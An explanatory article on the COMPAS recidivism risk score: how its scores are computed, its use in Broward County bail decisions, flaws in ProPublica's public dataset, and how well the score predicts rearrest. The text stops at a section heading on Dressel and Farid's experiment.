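# The COMPAS recidivism risk score: its data, its correlations with race and sex, and its use in pretrial release decisions

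## What COMPAS is and what a bail judge has to decide

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that scores people in the criminal justice system on their risk of offending again. The American company Northpointe, renamed equivant in 2017, makes and sells it. Prisons, probation departments and courts in several US states have used it. In Broward County, Florida, judges saw the scores when they decided whether an arrested person should wait for trial at home or in jail. The Broward scores later became a standard test case in research on whether algorithms can be fair.

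### From treatment planning to the courtroom

Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Traverse City, Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. According to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), Wells had built a system for classifying the prisoners in his jail, and Brennan wanted to improve on the leading risk score of the day, the Canadian Level of Service Inventory, with a tool that covered the main theories of why people commit crimes. The first version of COMPAS dates from 1998.

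The two men built COMPAS for the corrections industry. A probation officer has to decide how closely to supervise someone and whether drug treatment or job training should come first, and a risk level alone is not much help with that. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) therefore separates risk scales, which predict new offences, from needs scales, which describe problems a treatment plan could address, such as substance abuse or unstable housing. COMPAS has three risk scales and about twenty needs scales, which suggests that the emphasis was on needs.

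Courts began using COMPAS later. Brennan testified in a Wisconsin case that he had not designed the software for sentencing and had wanted to "stay away from the courts", though he softened as he saw how many decisions courts make. New York State began a pilot with people on probation in 2001 and by 2010 had extended the tool to every probation department outside New York City. Judges in nearly all the state's counties came to see the results at sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 for every step from sentencing to parole. Broward's sheriff had adopted it in 2008 for pretrial decisions, which concern people not yet convicted of the charges against them.

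### From answers to a score

The full questionnaire has 137 items. The defendant answers some, and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. Angwin and colleagues cite questions about whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many friends take illegal drugs, and how often the person got into fights at school. For other items, the defendant agrees or disagrees with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal". None of the questions is about race. According to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers to questions from prospective customers, agencies can give the defendant a form, read out a script or hold a looser guided conversation. A few deliberately bizarre items help staff spot people who are hiding something.

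Most of the 137 items have no effect on the risk scores. A 2018 article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the great majority of the items measure needs and that the risk model has "six inputs only". A single input can combine several answers, and the scale for vocational and educational problems draws on 11 items. Northpointe's table gives 25 items for the general recidivism scale and 28 for the violent recidivism scale, so each score probably uses about a fifth of the questionnaire.

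The software multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For violent recidivism, Northpointe has published the form of this sum:

raw score = − (w₁ × current age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

"Noncompliance" here means a record of failing under supervision, for example on probation. Northpointe set each weight according to how strongly the input correlated with later offences against persons in its study data. Both ages have negative weights, so a person who is older, or who was first arrested at a later age, gets a lower score. The day before *Machine Bias* appeared, Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Outsiders therefore know whether each input raises or lowers the score, but not by how much.

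Age evidently weighs very heavily in the COMPAS violent recidivism score. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, with past arrests for two assaults, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. He ranks in the top tenth for history of violence, yet his violent recidivism score is 3 out of 10. If he were 25, with a first arrest at 16, the score would be 8. Northpointe uses this example to reassure probation officers that a surprising score isn't necessarily a malfunction, since age is among the best predictors of violence. The formula also leaves out the current charge. The company's researchers found that a violent offence in the present case did not help to predict later violence in general.

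The weighted sum is a raw score, which has no meaning on its own. In Northpointe's reference data, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87. To give a raw score meaning, the software compares it with those of a norm group, made up of people whom agencies had already assessed. Northpointe ranked the norm group from lowest raw score to highest and divided it into ten roughly equal groups, called deciles. In its composite norm group of 7,381 people, a general recidivism score above 0.2 and up to 0.4 falls in the eighth decile, so a person with a raw score of 0.3 gets an 8. The eighth decile spans 0.2 points and the first more than 1.5, so a small change in the answers can move one person up a decile and leave another in the same one.

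The last step assigns a risk category: low for decile scores from 1 to 4, medium from 5 to 7, and high from 8 to 10. These cutoffs are conventions that an agency can change. Northpointe suggests that a rural community might want "high" to begin at 7 on the violence scale, while a large city might keep it at 8 or consider 9.

The agency also picks one of eight norm groups, four for each sex: prison or parole, jail, probation, and a composite of these. The same raw score can fall in a different decile depending on the group. Northpointe's default is the composite group for the person's own sex, but Broward's version had no separate calibration for men and women, according to *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), a study Florida State University carried out for the county sheriff.

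### Why an 8 does not mean 80%

In a norm group of 1,000 people ranked from lowest to highest raw score, the hundred ranked 701st to 800th define the eighth decile. A defendant who gets an 8 has a raw score in their range, higher than those of 700 people in the group and lower than those of 200. This ranking does not determine how often people with that score are rearrested. The same 8 would correspond to a 30% risk of rearrest if police later rearrested 30 of the hundred, and to a 60% risk if they rearrested 60.

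Blomberg and colleagues followed people released before trial from the Broward County jail. Within twelve months, police had rearrested 58.4% of those who scored 8 for recidivism. Of those who scored 8 for violence, 11.1% had a new arrest for a violent offence, and of those who scored 8 for failure to appear, 19.3% had missed a court hearing. All of these people were labelled "high risk", and a judge who sees that label for violence could easily assume the chance of a violent arrest is much higher than one in nine.

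Northpointe describes its method as a way to identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals, and tells agencies to expect their staff to disagree with the computed risk in about a tenth of cases.

### The three scores before trial

Broward's court received three decile scores for each person: recidivism, violence and failure to appear (missing a court date).

The recidivism scale draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency. Northpointe built it to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, including minor offences such as driving with an expired licence. The company's researchers developed it using people entering probation or awaiting sentencing, rather than people who had just been arrested. The violence scale uses the formula above and is meant to predict only offences against persons.

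The failure-to-appear scale is the hardest of the three to describe, because Northpointe's guide sets out a related but different instrument, the Pretrial Release Risk Scale. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) lists the eight items in its second version:

- pending charges or holds
- the category of the most serious current offence
- past jail sentences of more than 30 days
- past failures to appear
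- arrests or charges for new crimes while on pretrial release
- a history of drug abuse
- length of time in the community
- employment

Northpointe developed that scale in 2009 and 2010 from the records of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. Broward had begun scoring people in May 2008, so its original failure-to-appear score must have come from something else. The Michigan scale also combines missed hearings and new felony arrests into one outcome, while Broward's court saw separate scores. It is still a reasonable guide to the kinds of facts used in such a prediction.

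Broward's pretrial staff used COMPAS scales covering criminal involvement, noncompliance, past and current violence, unstable housing, substance abuse, education and work. Blomberg and colleagues don't list criminal associates, although Northpointe names them among the main components of the recidivism scale. Broward may have used a shortened version.

### What the judge has to decide

Pretrial release is freedom between arrest and trial, while the law still presumes the arrested person innocent. Florida's constitution, which a Florida District Court of Appeal (2024) quotes, entitles everyone facing a criminal charge to release "on reasonable conditions", with two exceptions. The first is for capital offences and offences punishable by life imprisonment, when the proof of guilt is strong. The second is for cases in which no conditions could protect the community, ensure the accused appears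 at trial or preserve the integrity of the judicial process.

After an arrest, the police take the person to jail, where staff record the charges. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that most defendants in Broward also answer the COMPAS questionnaire at this point. Some people then leave without seeing a judge by posting an amount from a standard bond schedule. The others go to a first appearance hearing. If the charge could justify detention, Florida Statutes' *Pretrial detention and release* (2025) allows the police to hold the person for up to 24 hours before that hearing or before the prosecutor asks for detention.

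Florida Statutes' *Purpose of and criteria for bail determination* (2025) sets two aims: to make sure that the defendant comes back to court, and to protect the community from unreasonable danger in the meantime. The 2014 text, in force when Broward was producing the scores that researchers now study, has the same wording. So the judge at this hearing has to predict whether the defendant will return and whether they will endanger anyone before the trial, rather than decide guilt.

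Rule 3.131 of the Florida Rules of Criminal Procedure arranges the possible answers in order, and the judge must choose the first that gives reasonable protection, or a combination if no single one is enough:

- release on recognizance, which is a promise to return;
- an unsecured bond, under which the defendant pays nothing now but owes a set sum after a missed hearing;
- conditions without money, such as a curfew, regular reporting, drug treatment or a ban on firearms;
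- money bail, either as a cash deposit or through a surety who guarantees the sum.

The rule creates a presumption in favour of release without money bail. If a judge sets money bail, a defendant who cannot pay it stays in jail even though nobody has ordered detention. The court may then reconsider the amount but does not have to lower it.

To detain a defendant outright, the prosecutor normally has to request it and show the need, and the court has to find a substantial probability that the case meets one of the grounds in the statute, such as a threat to the community that no conditions could contain. For the most serious of the "dangerous crimes" on a statutory list, the prosecutor or the court must now start the detention process. Florida has tightened these rules. Under an earlier text of the law on the Florida House of Representatives website, a judge at first appearance could release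 someone on a dangerous-crime charge with electronic monitoring or on recognizance, after putting the reasons on record. Current law bars nonmonetary release on such a charge at that hearing once the judge finds probable cause.

The judge must weigh the charge, the strength of the evidence, family ties, length of residence, work, finances, mental condition, past convictions and missed court dates. The list doesn't mention risk scores, which presumably fall under its closing words, "any other facts the court considers relevant". Some of the listed facts, especially the criminal record, are also used in the COMPAS scales. But the published inputs don't include the strength of the evidence, and the violence formula leaves out the current charge, so the judge would still have to weigh other facts even if the score were perfect.

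The scores also fit the two legal questions rather loosely. The failure-to-appear score matches the question of whether a defendant will return to court well, and the violence score bears on the question of danger. The recidivism score, which most later research uses, covers any offence, however minor, over two years, but the judge has to assess danger in the months before trial. In 2010, when Broward had already been scoring defendants for two years, Blomberg and colleagues noted that there appeared to be no published research validating COMPAS for missed hearings or arrests before trial, and they set out to supply some.

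The tool became famous in 2016, when ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Angwin and colleagues reported that the predictions were wrong in different ways for Black and white defendants, and called the software biased. Northpointe rejected the analysis. Statisticians and computer scientists joined the dispute because the two sides measured fairness differently and each had data to support its claim. ProPublica also put its data online, which let anyone compare the scores of thousands of defendants with their race, sex, age, criminal record and later arrests, even though Northpointe would not disclose its commercial formula.

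## The public dataset: how it was built, what it leaves out and where it is wrong

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is in a state with strong open-records laws. In response to a public records request, the sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. To check whether the predictions came true, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from Florida's Department of Corrections. ProPublica's online repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, holds the combined database and the notebook with the reporters' calculations. Most other researchers use smaller tables that ProPublica exported from the database.

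### Linking scores to arrests

Larson and colleagues linked scores to criminal records by first name, last name and date of birth, as Blomberg and colleagues had done. A misspelt name or wrong birth date can cause this method to miss a person's arrest or assign them someone else's. Larson and colleagues found errors in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases, a rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, allowing for the margin of error, between 140 and 400 of the 7,214 people in the most widely used table have a wrong record.

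Barenstein (2019) notes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that it is unclear how the data record people who moved away from Florida or died. They presumably count as people who did not reoffend. An arrest in a neighbouring county could also be missing, since the charges come from Broward County's clerk.

To identify the arrest that led to each COMPAS assessment, the reporters then looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment. They removed people for whom they found none. They defined recidivism as a later offence that led to a jail booking, based on ProPublica's interpretation of a 2009 Northpointe study, which had counted arrests that involved fingerprinting, a charge and a court filing. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances, and charges for crimes that predated the screening. For violent recidivism they used the FBI's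 category of murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. This category leaves out simple assault, so it is narrower than the "offences against persons" that Northpointe's violence scale is meant to predict.

They also did not count arrests for missing a court hearing. That makes sense for a study of new crimes, but it means the recidivism labels can't be used to test the failure-to-appear score. Larson and colleagues did not analyse that score.

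The two-year follow-up period fits the recidivism scale but not the bail decision. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that two years can run well past the end of the original case, so some of the arrests happened when the person was no longer awaiting trial.

The dataset uses the sheriff's office's classification of race: Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or, in 343 cases, "Other". Nobody can be recorded as both Hispanic and Black, or both Hispanic and white, although the US census treats Hispanic origin as separate from race. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice data in which officers' racial labels for the same people were inconsistent, except for people labelled Black. If Broward's records are similar, the distinction between "white" and "Hispanic" is probably the least reliable.

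The ages in the dataset are wrong. ProPublica calculated them as of April 2016, when it collected the data, instead of as of the screening. The screenings took place between January 2013 and December 2014, so everyone appears roughly one to three years too old. Someone who was 23 when they answered the questionnaire can fall outside the "under 25" band in ProPublica's regressions, which matters because the score depends heavily on age.

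### From 18,610 people to 7,214

Studies of "the COMPAS data" report different numbers of people because ProPublica made several cuts and published tables from different stages.

| People | Group | How ProPublica arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 18,610 | Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | Public records request |
| 11,757 | People scored before trial | Removed scores from probation, parole and other stages |
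| 10,331 | People with usable records | Removed 756 people for no known reason and 670 others without a matching case |
| 7,214 | The two-year file | Removed 3,115 people with no new arrest and less than two years of freedom on record, and 2 without a risk category |
| 6,172 | Sample for the recidivism regression | Removed people whose case details were missing or did not fit |
| 4,020 | Sample for the violence regression | Started from a separate file without people whose only new arrests were for non-violent offences |

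The 756 omitted people are the last in the list of pretrial defendants, with ID numbers from 11002 to 11757. The numbers don't follow the order of screening, and Barenstein found that many of the 756 had been screened early enough for a full two-year follow-up. Late screening therefore can't explain the omission, which looks like a mistake. If the numbering is more or less arbitrary, omitting them does little harm beyond shrinking the sample.

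The cut from 7,214 people to 6,172 matters because many later studies repeat it. ProPublica's code drops people whose arrest or charge date is more than 30 days from the assessment and people whose charge is neither a felony nor a misdemeanour. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, describes this code as the standard way to prepare the file. ProPublica needed the case details for its regressions, which control for the seriousness of the charge, but not for counting the score's errors, so it used all 7,214 people for that count.

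Barenstein points out that the published violence file leaves out everyone whose only new arrest was for a non-violent offence, though they should have been counted as people without a violent arrest. The regression sample of 4,020 includes 652 violent recidivists (16%), while the fuller group of 6,454 that ProPublica used for its table of errors includes 736 (11%). The smaller sample therefore overstates the share of violent recidivists by nearly half.

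There is also a raw file, in which each row is one score on one scale, so an assessment takes up three rows. People easily mistake it for a bigger version of the other files. According to Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination*, it has 60,843 rows, which makes about 20,280 assessments. That is more than the 18,610 people because some completed the questionnaire more than once. The raw file includes people on probation and has no records of later arrests. It also shows a sharp, unexplained drop in screenings in June and July 2013, which suggests that the drop was already in the county's data when ProPublica received them.

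### The 998 people who do not belong

ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so people screened after 1 April 2014 have less than two years of follow-up, and a two-year study should exclude them. Time in custody shortens the useful follow-up further, since a person in jail has little chance to be arrested again. On average, people in ProPublica's data had spent 623 days out of custody, less than two years.

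The reporters did apply a filter. According to their notebook, as quoted in *Predicting Crime*, an online text about the data, they kept people who had either recidivated within two years or spent at least two years outside a correctional facility. Because meeting either condition was enough, the only people screened late who remain are recidivists. If two people were screened on 1 October 2014 and only one was arrested again, that December, the filter keeps that person but drops the other, who had only 18 months of follow-up.

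Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did this work independently of his job, found the mistake by plotting the number of people by screening date. In each quarter from the start of 2013 to March 2014, between 35% and 38% of the people in the two-year file were recidivists. The share rose to 99% in the next quarter and 100% for the rest of 2014. All 998 people in the file who were screened after 1 April 2014 were recidivists.

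With these people included, 3,251 of 7,214 count as recidivists, a base rate (the share of a group recorded as recidivist) of 45.1%. Without them, 2,253 of 6,216 do, or 36.2%. The regression sample of 6,172 comes from the same file and has the same problem, with a base rate of 45.5%.

The effect on other statistics depends on whether their calculation includes the recidivists. The table sorts everyone by score and outcome, and combines medium and high scores, as ProPublica did.

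| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years (both files) | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| New arrest, two-year file | 1,216 | 2,035 |
| New arrest, corrected file | 841 | 1,412 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest who had a medium or high score. It is calculated from the top row alone, as 1,282 ÷ (2,681 + 1,282) = 32.3%. All 998 misplaced people had a new arrest, so removing them does not change the rate. The same is true for Black and white defendants separately, so the correction does not change ProPublica's best-known finding.

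The positive predictive value, the share of people with a medium or high score who had a new arrest, is calculated down a column instead, so it depends on the ratio of recidivists to non-recidivists. It is 2,035 ÷ (2,035 + 1,282), or 61%, in the two-year file and 1,412 ÷ (1,412 + 1,282), or 52%, in the corrected file. After the correction, then, nearly half of the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest within two years. Low scores look more accurate after the correction, because the share of low scorers without a new arrest rises from 69% to 76%.

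The false negative rate, the share of recidivists who had a low score, barely changes, from 37.4% to 37.3%. This is because 62% of the 998 had medium or high scores, close to the 63% among the other recidivists. Overall accuracy also changes little, from 65.4% to 65.8%, though predicting "no new arrest" for everyone in the corrected file would be right 64% of the time.

Barenstein's correction is deliberately simple and leaves a small imbalance, because people without a new arrest still needed two years out of custody to be included in the file, while recidivists did not. To check whether this mattered, he tried an earlier cutoff of 15 January 2014 and got a base rate of 36.3%. He also ran a survival analysis, which can include people with short follow-ups by counting them only for the time their records cover. It gave a two-year rate of 34% for all 10,331 people. The true rate for Broward's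 defendants is therefore probably in the mid-thirties, and 45% is far too high to be plausible.

No one described the error in print for three years. Northpointe did not notice it when using the same file in its 2016 defence of COMPAS, and neither did three criminal justice researchers who used the file in a rejoinder to ProPublica that year.

### What the file does not contain

The public file has around 50 columns, but most of what goes into a COMPAS score is not among them. Fabris and colleagues, drawing on Northpointe's reply to ProPublica, list several missing inputs:

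- the criminal involvement scale
- the drug problems scale
- age at first adjudication
- arrest rate
- the vocational and educational scale

This limits what anyone can conclude by comparing people who look alike in the file. Two defendants of the same age with the same number of prior offences may have given different answers about drugs or work, and those answers could explain a difference between their scores.

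The file also doesn't clearly record who was released before trial. Researchers have to infer the judge's decision from the dates on which people entered and left jail, some of which are missing. One researcher might count anyone who left jail within three days as released, and another might allow a month, so they would be studying different groups. A quick release also may not reflect a judge's decision, because the person may have paid a standard bond without ever seeing a judge.

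### Outcomes of people who stay in jail

Missing release records matter more because defendants don't all have the same opportunity to be arrested again. A defendant held in jail until trial can't skip a hearing and has almost no chance to commit a crime such as burglary, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", is known only for people who were released. If judges are good at spotting risk, the people they release are lower risk than the people they detain, and a study of released defendants will understate the risk of the whole group. It may also understate how well a score predicts, because when judges detain many of the highest scorers, the remaining defendants have more similar scores and are harder to tell apart by risk.

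Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, worked around this problem for New York City. Their data cover 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013 and 268 judges, who released 73% of defendants. A rota assigns judges to court shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to strict or lenient judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and differences between judges in outcomes after release come from how many people each judge releases.

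Suppose one judge releases 60% of defendants, and 30% of those released then miss court or have a new arrest. Another judge, with the same population of defendants, releases 80%, and the figure rises to 35% because the additional defendants are riskier. If the trend continues in a straight line, a judge who released everyone would see 40% of defendants miss court or have a new arrest. That is the risk for the whole group, including the people whom real judges kept in jail. Arnold and colleagues fitted straight and curved lines through the results of the 268 judges. With their most flexible method, they estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or have a new arrest before trial if released.

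They wanted these numbers in order to test an algorithm, one they had trained themselves on released defendants without using race. They asked whether it would recommend release equally often for white and Black defendants who would behave in the same way. For each race, the calculation needs three quantities:

- T, the share of defendants whom the algorithm would release
- μ, the share who would commit misconduct if released
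- ρ, the share who would commit misconduct *and* whom the algorithm would release

The algorithm's release rates for the two kinds of defendant are then:

among people who would commit misconduct: ρ ÷ μ

among people who would not: (T − ρ) ÷ (1 − μ)

T is easy to calculate, because the algorithm can score everyone, jailed or not. The other two depend on unseen behaviour, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated both from the judges, estimating ρ at 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing ρ by μ shows that the algorithm would release about 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49% of the Black defendants who would. Averaged over defendants who would and would not commit misconduct, the release rate is about 8 percentage points higher for white defendants.

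When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants, the gap was just 1.2 points smaller. That is somewhat reassuring, but New York released nearly three quarters of its defendants, so they did not have to extrapolate very far. The result also depends on the trend continuing among people whom almost no judge releases. The error could be larger in a county that detains more people or whose judges choose differently.

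Their method would be hard to apply to the ProPublica file, which lacks a clear release decision. The problem also differs somewhat in Broward. Because ProPublica counted time outside custody, many people who waited for trial in jail do have an outcome in the file. But that outcome describes their life after jail, perhaps after a conviction and on probation, so it doesn't show what they would have done if a judge had released them the day after their arrest. Barenstein also cites research by Bo Cowgill, an economist, who used the ProPublica data and concluded that longer detention affects later recidivism. If he is right, some of the arrests that seem to confirm a high score result partly from detention that the score made more likely.

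### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

The file records arrests and charges, but both COMPAS's makers and its critics usually talk about reoffending. Arrests and reoffending differ because many crimes never lead to an arrest and some people who are arrested did nothing illegal.

Such errors may affect some groups more than others, which would bias comparisons between them rather than just add noise. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 released defendants, 40 of whom commit a new offence. Police patrol one neighbourhood lightly and catch half of the 40. They patrol the other heavily and catch three quarters. The recorded recidivism rates are 20% and 30%, though people in both places reoffended at the same rate. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the second group as riskier, and every check against arrest records would support that rating.

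Past arrests, which feed into the score, have the same weakness. Bao and colleagues quote the law professor Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who could infer very little from three past arrests on a Black man's record because police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. She saw three arrests on a white man's record as a bad sign. If policing in Broward was similar, the same number in the "prior offences" column means different things for Black and white defendants. Comparing the score with later arrests won't reveal the problem, since the same policing produces both the past and the later arrests.

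A common answer is to look only at violent crime, where police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. This probably helps, but Bao and colleagues cite work by Riccardo Fogliato and others, who found that the chance of arrest for a violent offence also varies with the offender's race. Researchers in other fields add people's own reports of what they have done, which the Broward file doesn't have. Another option is to assume various amounts of bias in the arrest data and see how much it takes to change a conclusion. This shows how much the conclusion depends on the arrest records being accurate, though somebody still has to judge which amounts of bias are realistic.

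Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, draw a stronger conclusion: COMPAS is not biased as a measure of rearrest but is biased as a measure of reoffending. They argue that adjusting such a score for fairness may therefore sacrifice nothing that matters, because the accuracy it loses is in predicting arrests, which were the wrong target. The claim about bias is hard to dispute, but the claim about adjustment holds only if the adjustment is about the same size as the distortion in the arrest data. Since arrests are the dataset's only measure of crime, it can't show whether this is so. Too large an adjustment would add a new error in the other direction.

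### A benchmark by habit

These faults matter beyond the study of bail in Broward County because the file became a benchmark, a standard dataset on which researchers test new methods and compare them with older ones. Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning, published between 2014 and June 2021, and found that 81 used the COMPAS data. Only Adult, a table of incomes from the 1994 US census survey, appeared more often, with 118 uses. In a typical case, *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for trading off conflicting definitions of fairness and tests it on artificial data, on COMPAS and on product rankings from an online shop.

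Bao and colleagues think the way computer scientists publish explains much of this. Conferences often give authors less than a week to answer reviewers. An author who needs another experiment in that time will use a free dataset that records people's race, preferably a well-known one. Later authors repeat the experiment because reviewers may reject a paper that skips the usual datasets. The authors gain little by asking where the data came from, since the paper is about the method.

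They object partly to the mistakes that follow. One of them had several times reviewed papers that treated "high risk" as the *desirable* result for a defendant, because the file codes a new arrest as 1 and the method's formula treats 1 as the good outcome, such as getting a loan. They also object to uses without such mistakes. Readers may take a method that does well on the COMPAS file as progress for criminal justice, although nobody has asked how judges would use it or whether the labels mean what they seem to mean. They advise researchers to stop using criminal justice data as a generic example and to use well-designed simulations instead. They still encourage researchers to study criminal justice, working with people who know the courts.

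Fabris and colleagues judge the file a little less harshly, because it is fairly recent and its prediction task is realistic compared with the main alternatives. In German Credit, the other popular dataset, the loans date from the 1970s and the borrowers' sex can't be recovered. But they agree that COMPAS is a poor all-purpose benchmark, and give a technical reason. A method can equalise error rates between Black and white defendants in this file only as measured against the arrest labels. If those labels are distorted differently for the two groups, the error rates measured against actual reoffending may be as unequal as before. Fabris and colleagues also raise a privacy concern, because the file links full names and dates of birth to criminal histories and the people in it probably never agreed to that.

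The critique applies most strongly to papers that could demonstrate their technique on any tabular dataset. It applies less to research on COMPAS itself, because the Broward data have no obvious substitute. Such research can use the corrected file and state what an arrest does and doesn't measure.

It is less clear whether researchers have switched to the corrected file, because no one seems to have counted which version studies published in 2025 and 2026 used. The default sources still direct researchers to other versions. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* describes the dataset as unmaintained, with no update since 2017, two years before Barenstein's paper. Responsibly, a Python package for fairness research, loads the two-year file and repeats ProPublica's preparation steps. OpenML's *compass* (2022) offers another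 ProPublica table, originally made for the survival analysis of violent offences, as part of a general benchmark for machine learning on tabular data. Readers can usually identify the version from the number of people. A study with 7,214 or 6,172 people includes the 998 extra recidivists unless it describes a correction, and one with 6,216 has probably removed them.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, whose article appeared in August 2026, avoid the faulty two-year filter because they use the raw file and the variables they list include no later arrests. But in their appendix they describe 60,789 observations as if each were a different person, while their summary table shows that each of the three scales accounts for a third of the rows. Each person therefore appears about three times, and the average score of 3.6 mixes the risk of a new offence with the risk of missing court. They also call the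 data COMPAS's "training dataset", but Northpointe had developed its scales on other people, years before anyone in this file answered the questionnaire.

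## How well the score predicts a new arrest

Larson and colleagues wrote that the COMPAS score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time". Northpointe's study gives 68%, and ProPublica's table of scores and outcomes yields 65%. These figures measure different things, so all three can be right.

### 61%, 65% and 68%

The 65% is the accuracy, the share of all people whom the score sorted correctly. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a forecast of a new arrest and a low score as a forecast of none. In the two-year file, 2,681 low scorers had no new arrest and 2,035 medium or high scorers had one, so:

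accuracy = (2,681 + 2,035) ÷ 7,214 = 65.4%

ProPublica's 61% is the positive predictive value, the share of the 3,317 people with a medium or high score who were arrested again. ProPublica's wording makes it sound like the accuracy of all the predictions. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats this confusion when it calls the 61% similar to Northpointe's 68%.

Northpointe's 68% is a concordance, often called the AUC, and it needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. If the only scores were "low" and "medium or high", the concordance could be calculated from the table. About 63% of the people with a new arrest had the higher label, and 68% of the others had the lower one, so the person with a new arrest has the higher label in 42% of pairs (0.626 × 0.677).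 The order is reversed in 12% of pairs and the remaining 46% are ties, which gives a concordance of 65%.

Larson and colleagues instead used a survival model, which also accounts for how soon people were arrested and let them include 10,314 defendants. They got 63.6% with the three risk categories and 66.4% with the ten deciles, since a finer scale breaks more ties. All of these figures are below the 70% that counts as satisfactory under a rule of thumb that Northpointe itself quotes, where 60% to 70% is low to moderate. The score still carries some information. At any given time after screening, high scorers were 3.5 times as likely as low scorers to have a new arrest. In Northpointe's study the ratio was 5.6.

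COMPAS is fairly typical of pretrial tools in how well it predicts a new arrest. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an earlier survey of six such tools, including COMPAS, that found concordance of 64% to 73%. A second survey it cites found 57% to 75% in studies of more than 500 people.

### Compared with predicting no arrests at all

In the corrected two-year file, COMPAS is right 65.8% of the time, only two percentage points more than a prediction of "no new arrest" for everyone, which requires no information about the defendants and is right 63.8% of the time. The gap is wider in the original file, where the figures are 65% and 54.9%, but most of that gap comes from 998 recidivists who don't belong in the file.

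COMPAS predicts correctly for 4,093 of the 6,216 defendants, 130 more than the 3,963 for the trivial forecast that no one will have a new arrest. The gain is small because the two forecasts differ only on the 2,694 people with a medium or high score. COMPAS was right about the 1,412 of them who had a new arrest and wrong about the other 1,282. Predicting a new arrest for a group improves on the trivial forecast only if more than half of the group has one, and about 52% of this group did.

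The score can help a county allocate scarce places on a supervision programme. If a county had room for 2,694 of these people and chose them at random, it would reach about 976 of the 2,253 who later had a new arrest. If it chose everyone with a medium or high score, it would reach 1,412. The rate of new arrests was 52% among people with medium or high scores and 24% among low scorers. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference because it counts only whether each forecast was correct, and "no new arrest" is the best forecast both for a person with a 10% risk and for one with a 45% risk.

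### Why most violence warnings are wrong

For violent offences the gap between ranking and accuracy is much wider. ProPublica's table for the violence score covers 6,454 people:

| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| No new violent arrest within two years | 4,121 | 1,597 |
| New violent arrest | 347 | 389 |

Of the 1,986 people with a medium or high violence score, 389 were arrested for a violent offense, a positive predictive value of 20%. The true figure is probably lower, because Barenstein found the same screening-date error in ProPublica's violence data. The score's accuracy is 70%, whereas predicting that nobody will be arrested for violence would be 89% accurate. The violence score still ranks people about as well as the general score does, with a concordance of 65.1%.

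The likelihood ratio explains how this can be. It is the share of recidivists who get the warning divided by the share of non-recidivists who get it. For any new arrest the ratio is 62.6% ÷ 32.3%, or 1.94. For violence it is 52.9% ÷ 27.9%, or 1.89. The two warnings are therefore about equally informative, and each nearly doubles the odds of an arrest:

odds among people with the warning = odds in the whole group × likelihood ratio

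The odds of any new arrest in the corrected file are 2,253 to 3,963, or 0.57. Multiplying by 1.94 gives 1.10, a probability of 52%. The starting odds of a violent arrest are 736 to 5,718, or 0.13, and nearly doubling them gives only 0.24, a probability of 20%. The violence warning is usually wrong, mainly because violent arrests are rare.

For the violence warning to be right half the time, its likelihood ratio would have to be about 7.8. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that tools of this kind can't reach that ratio, because a concordance of 70% generally goes with ratios below 5 at the cut-offs agencies use. The paper tests its argument on 4,743 people from the ProPublica data, 17.3% of whom had a new violent arrest. The sample appears to come from the published violence file, which overstates that share. The warning would be right less often at a realistic base rate, so the overstatement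 doesn't weaken the argument.

### Dressel and Farid's experiment

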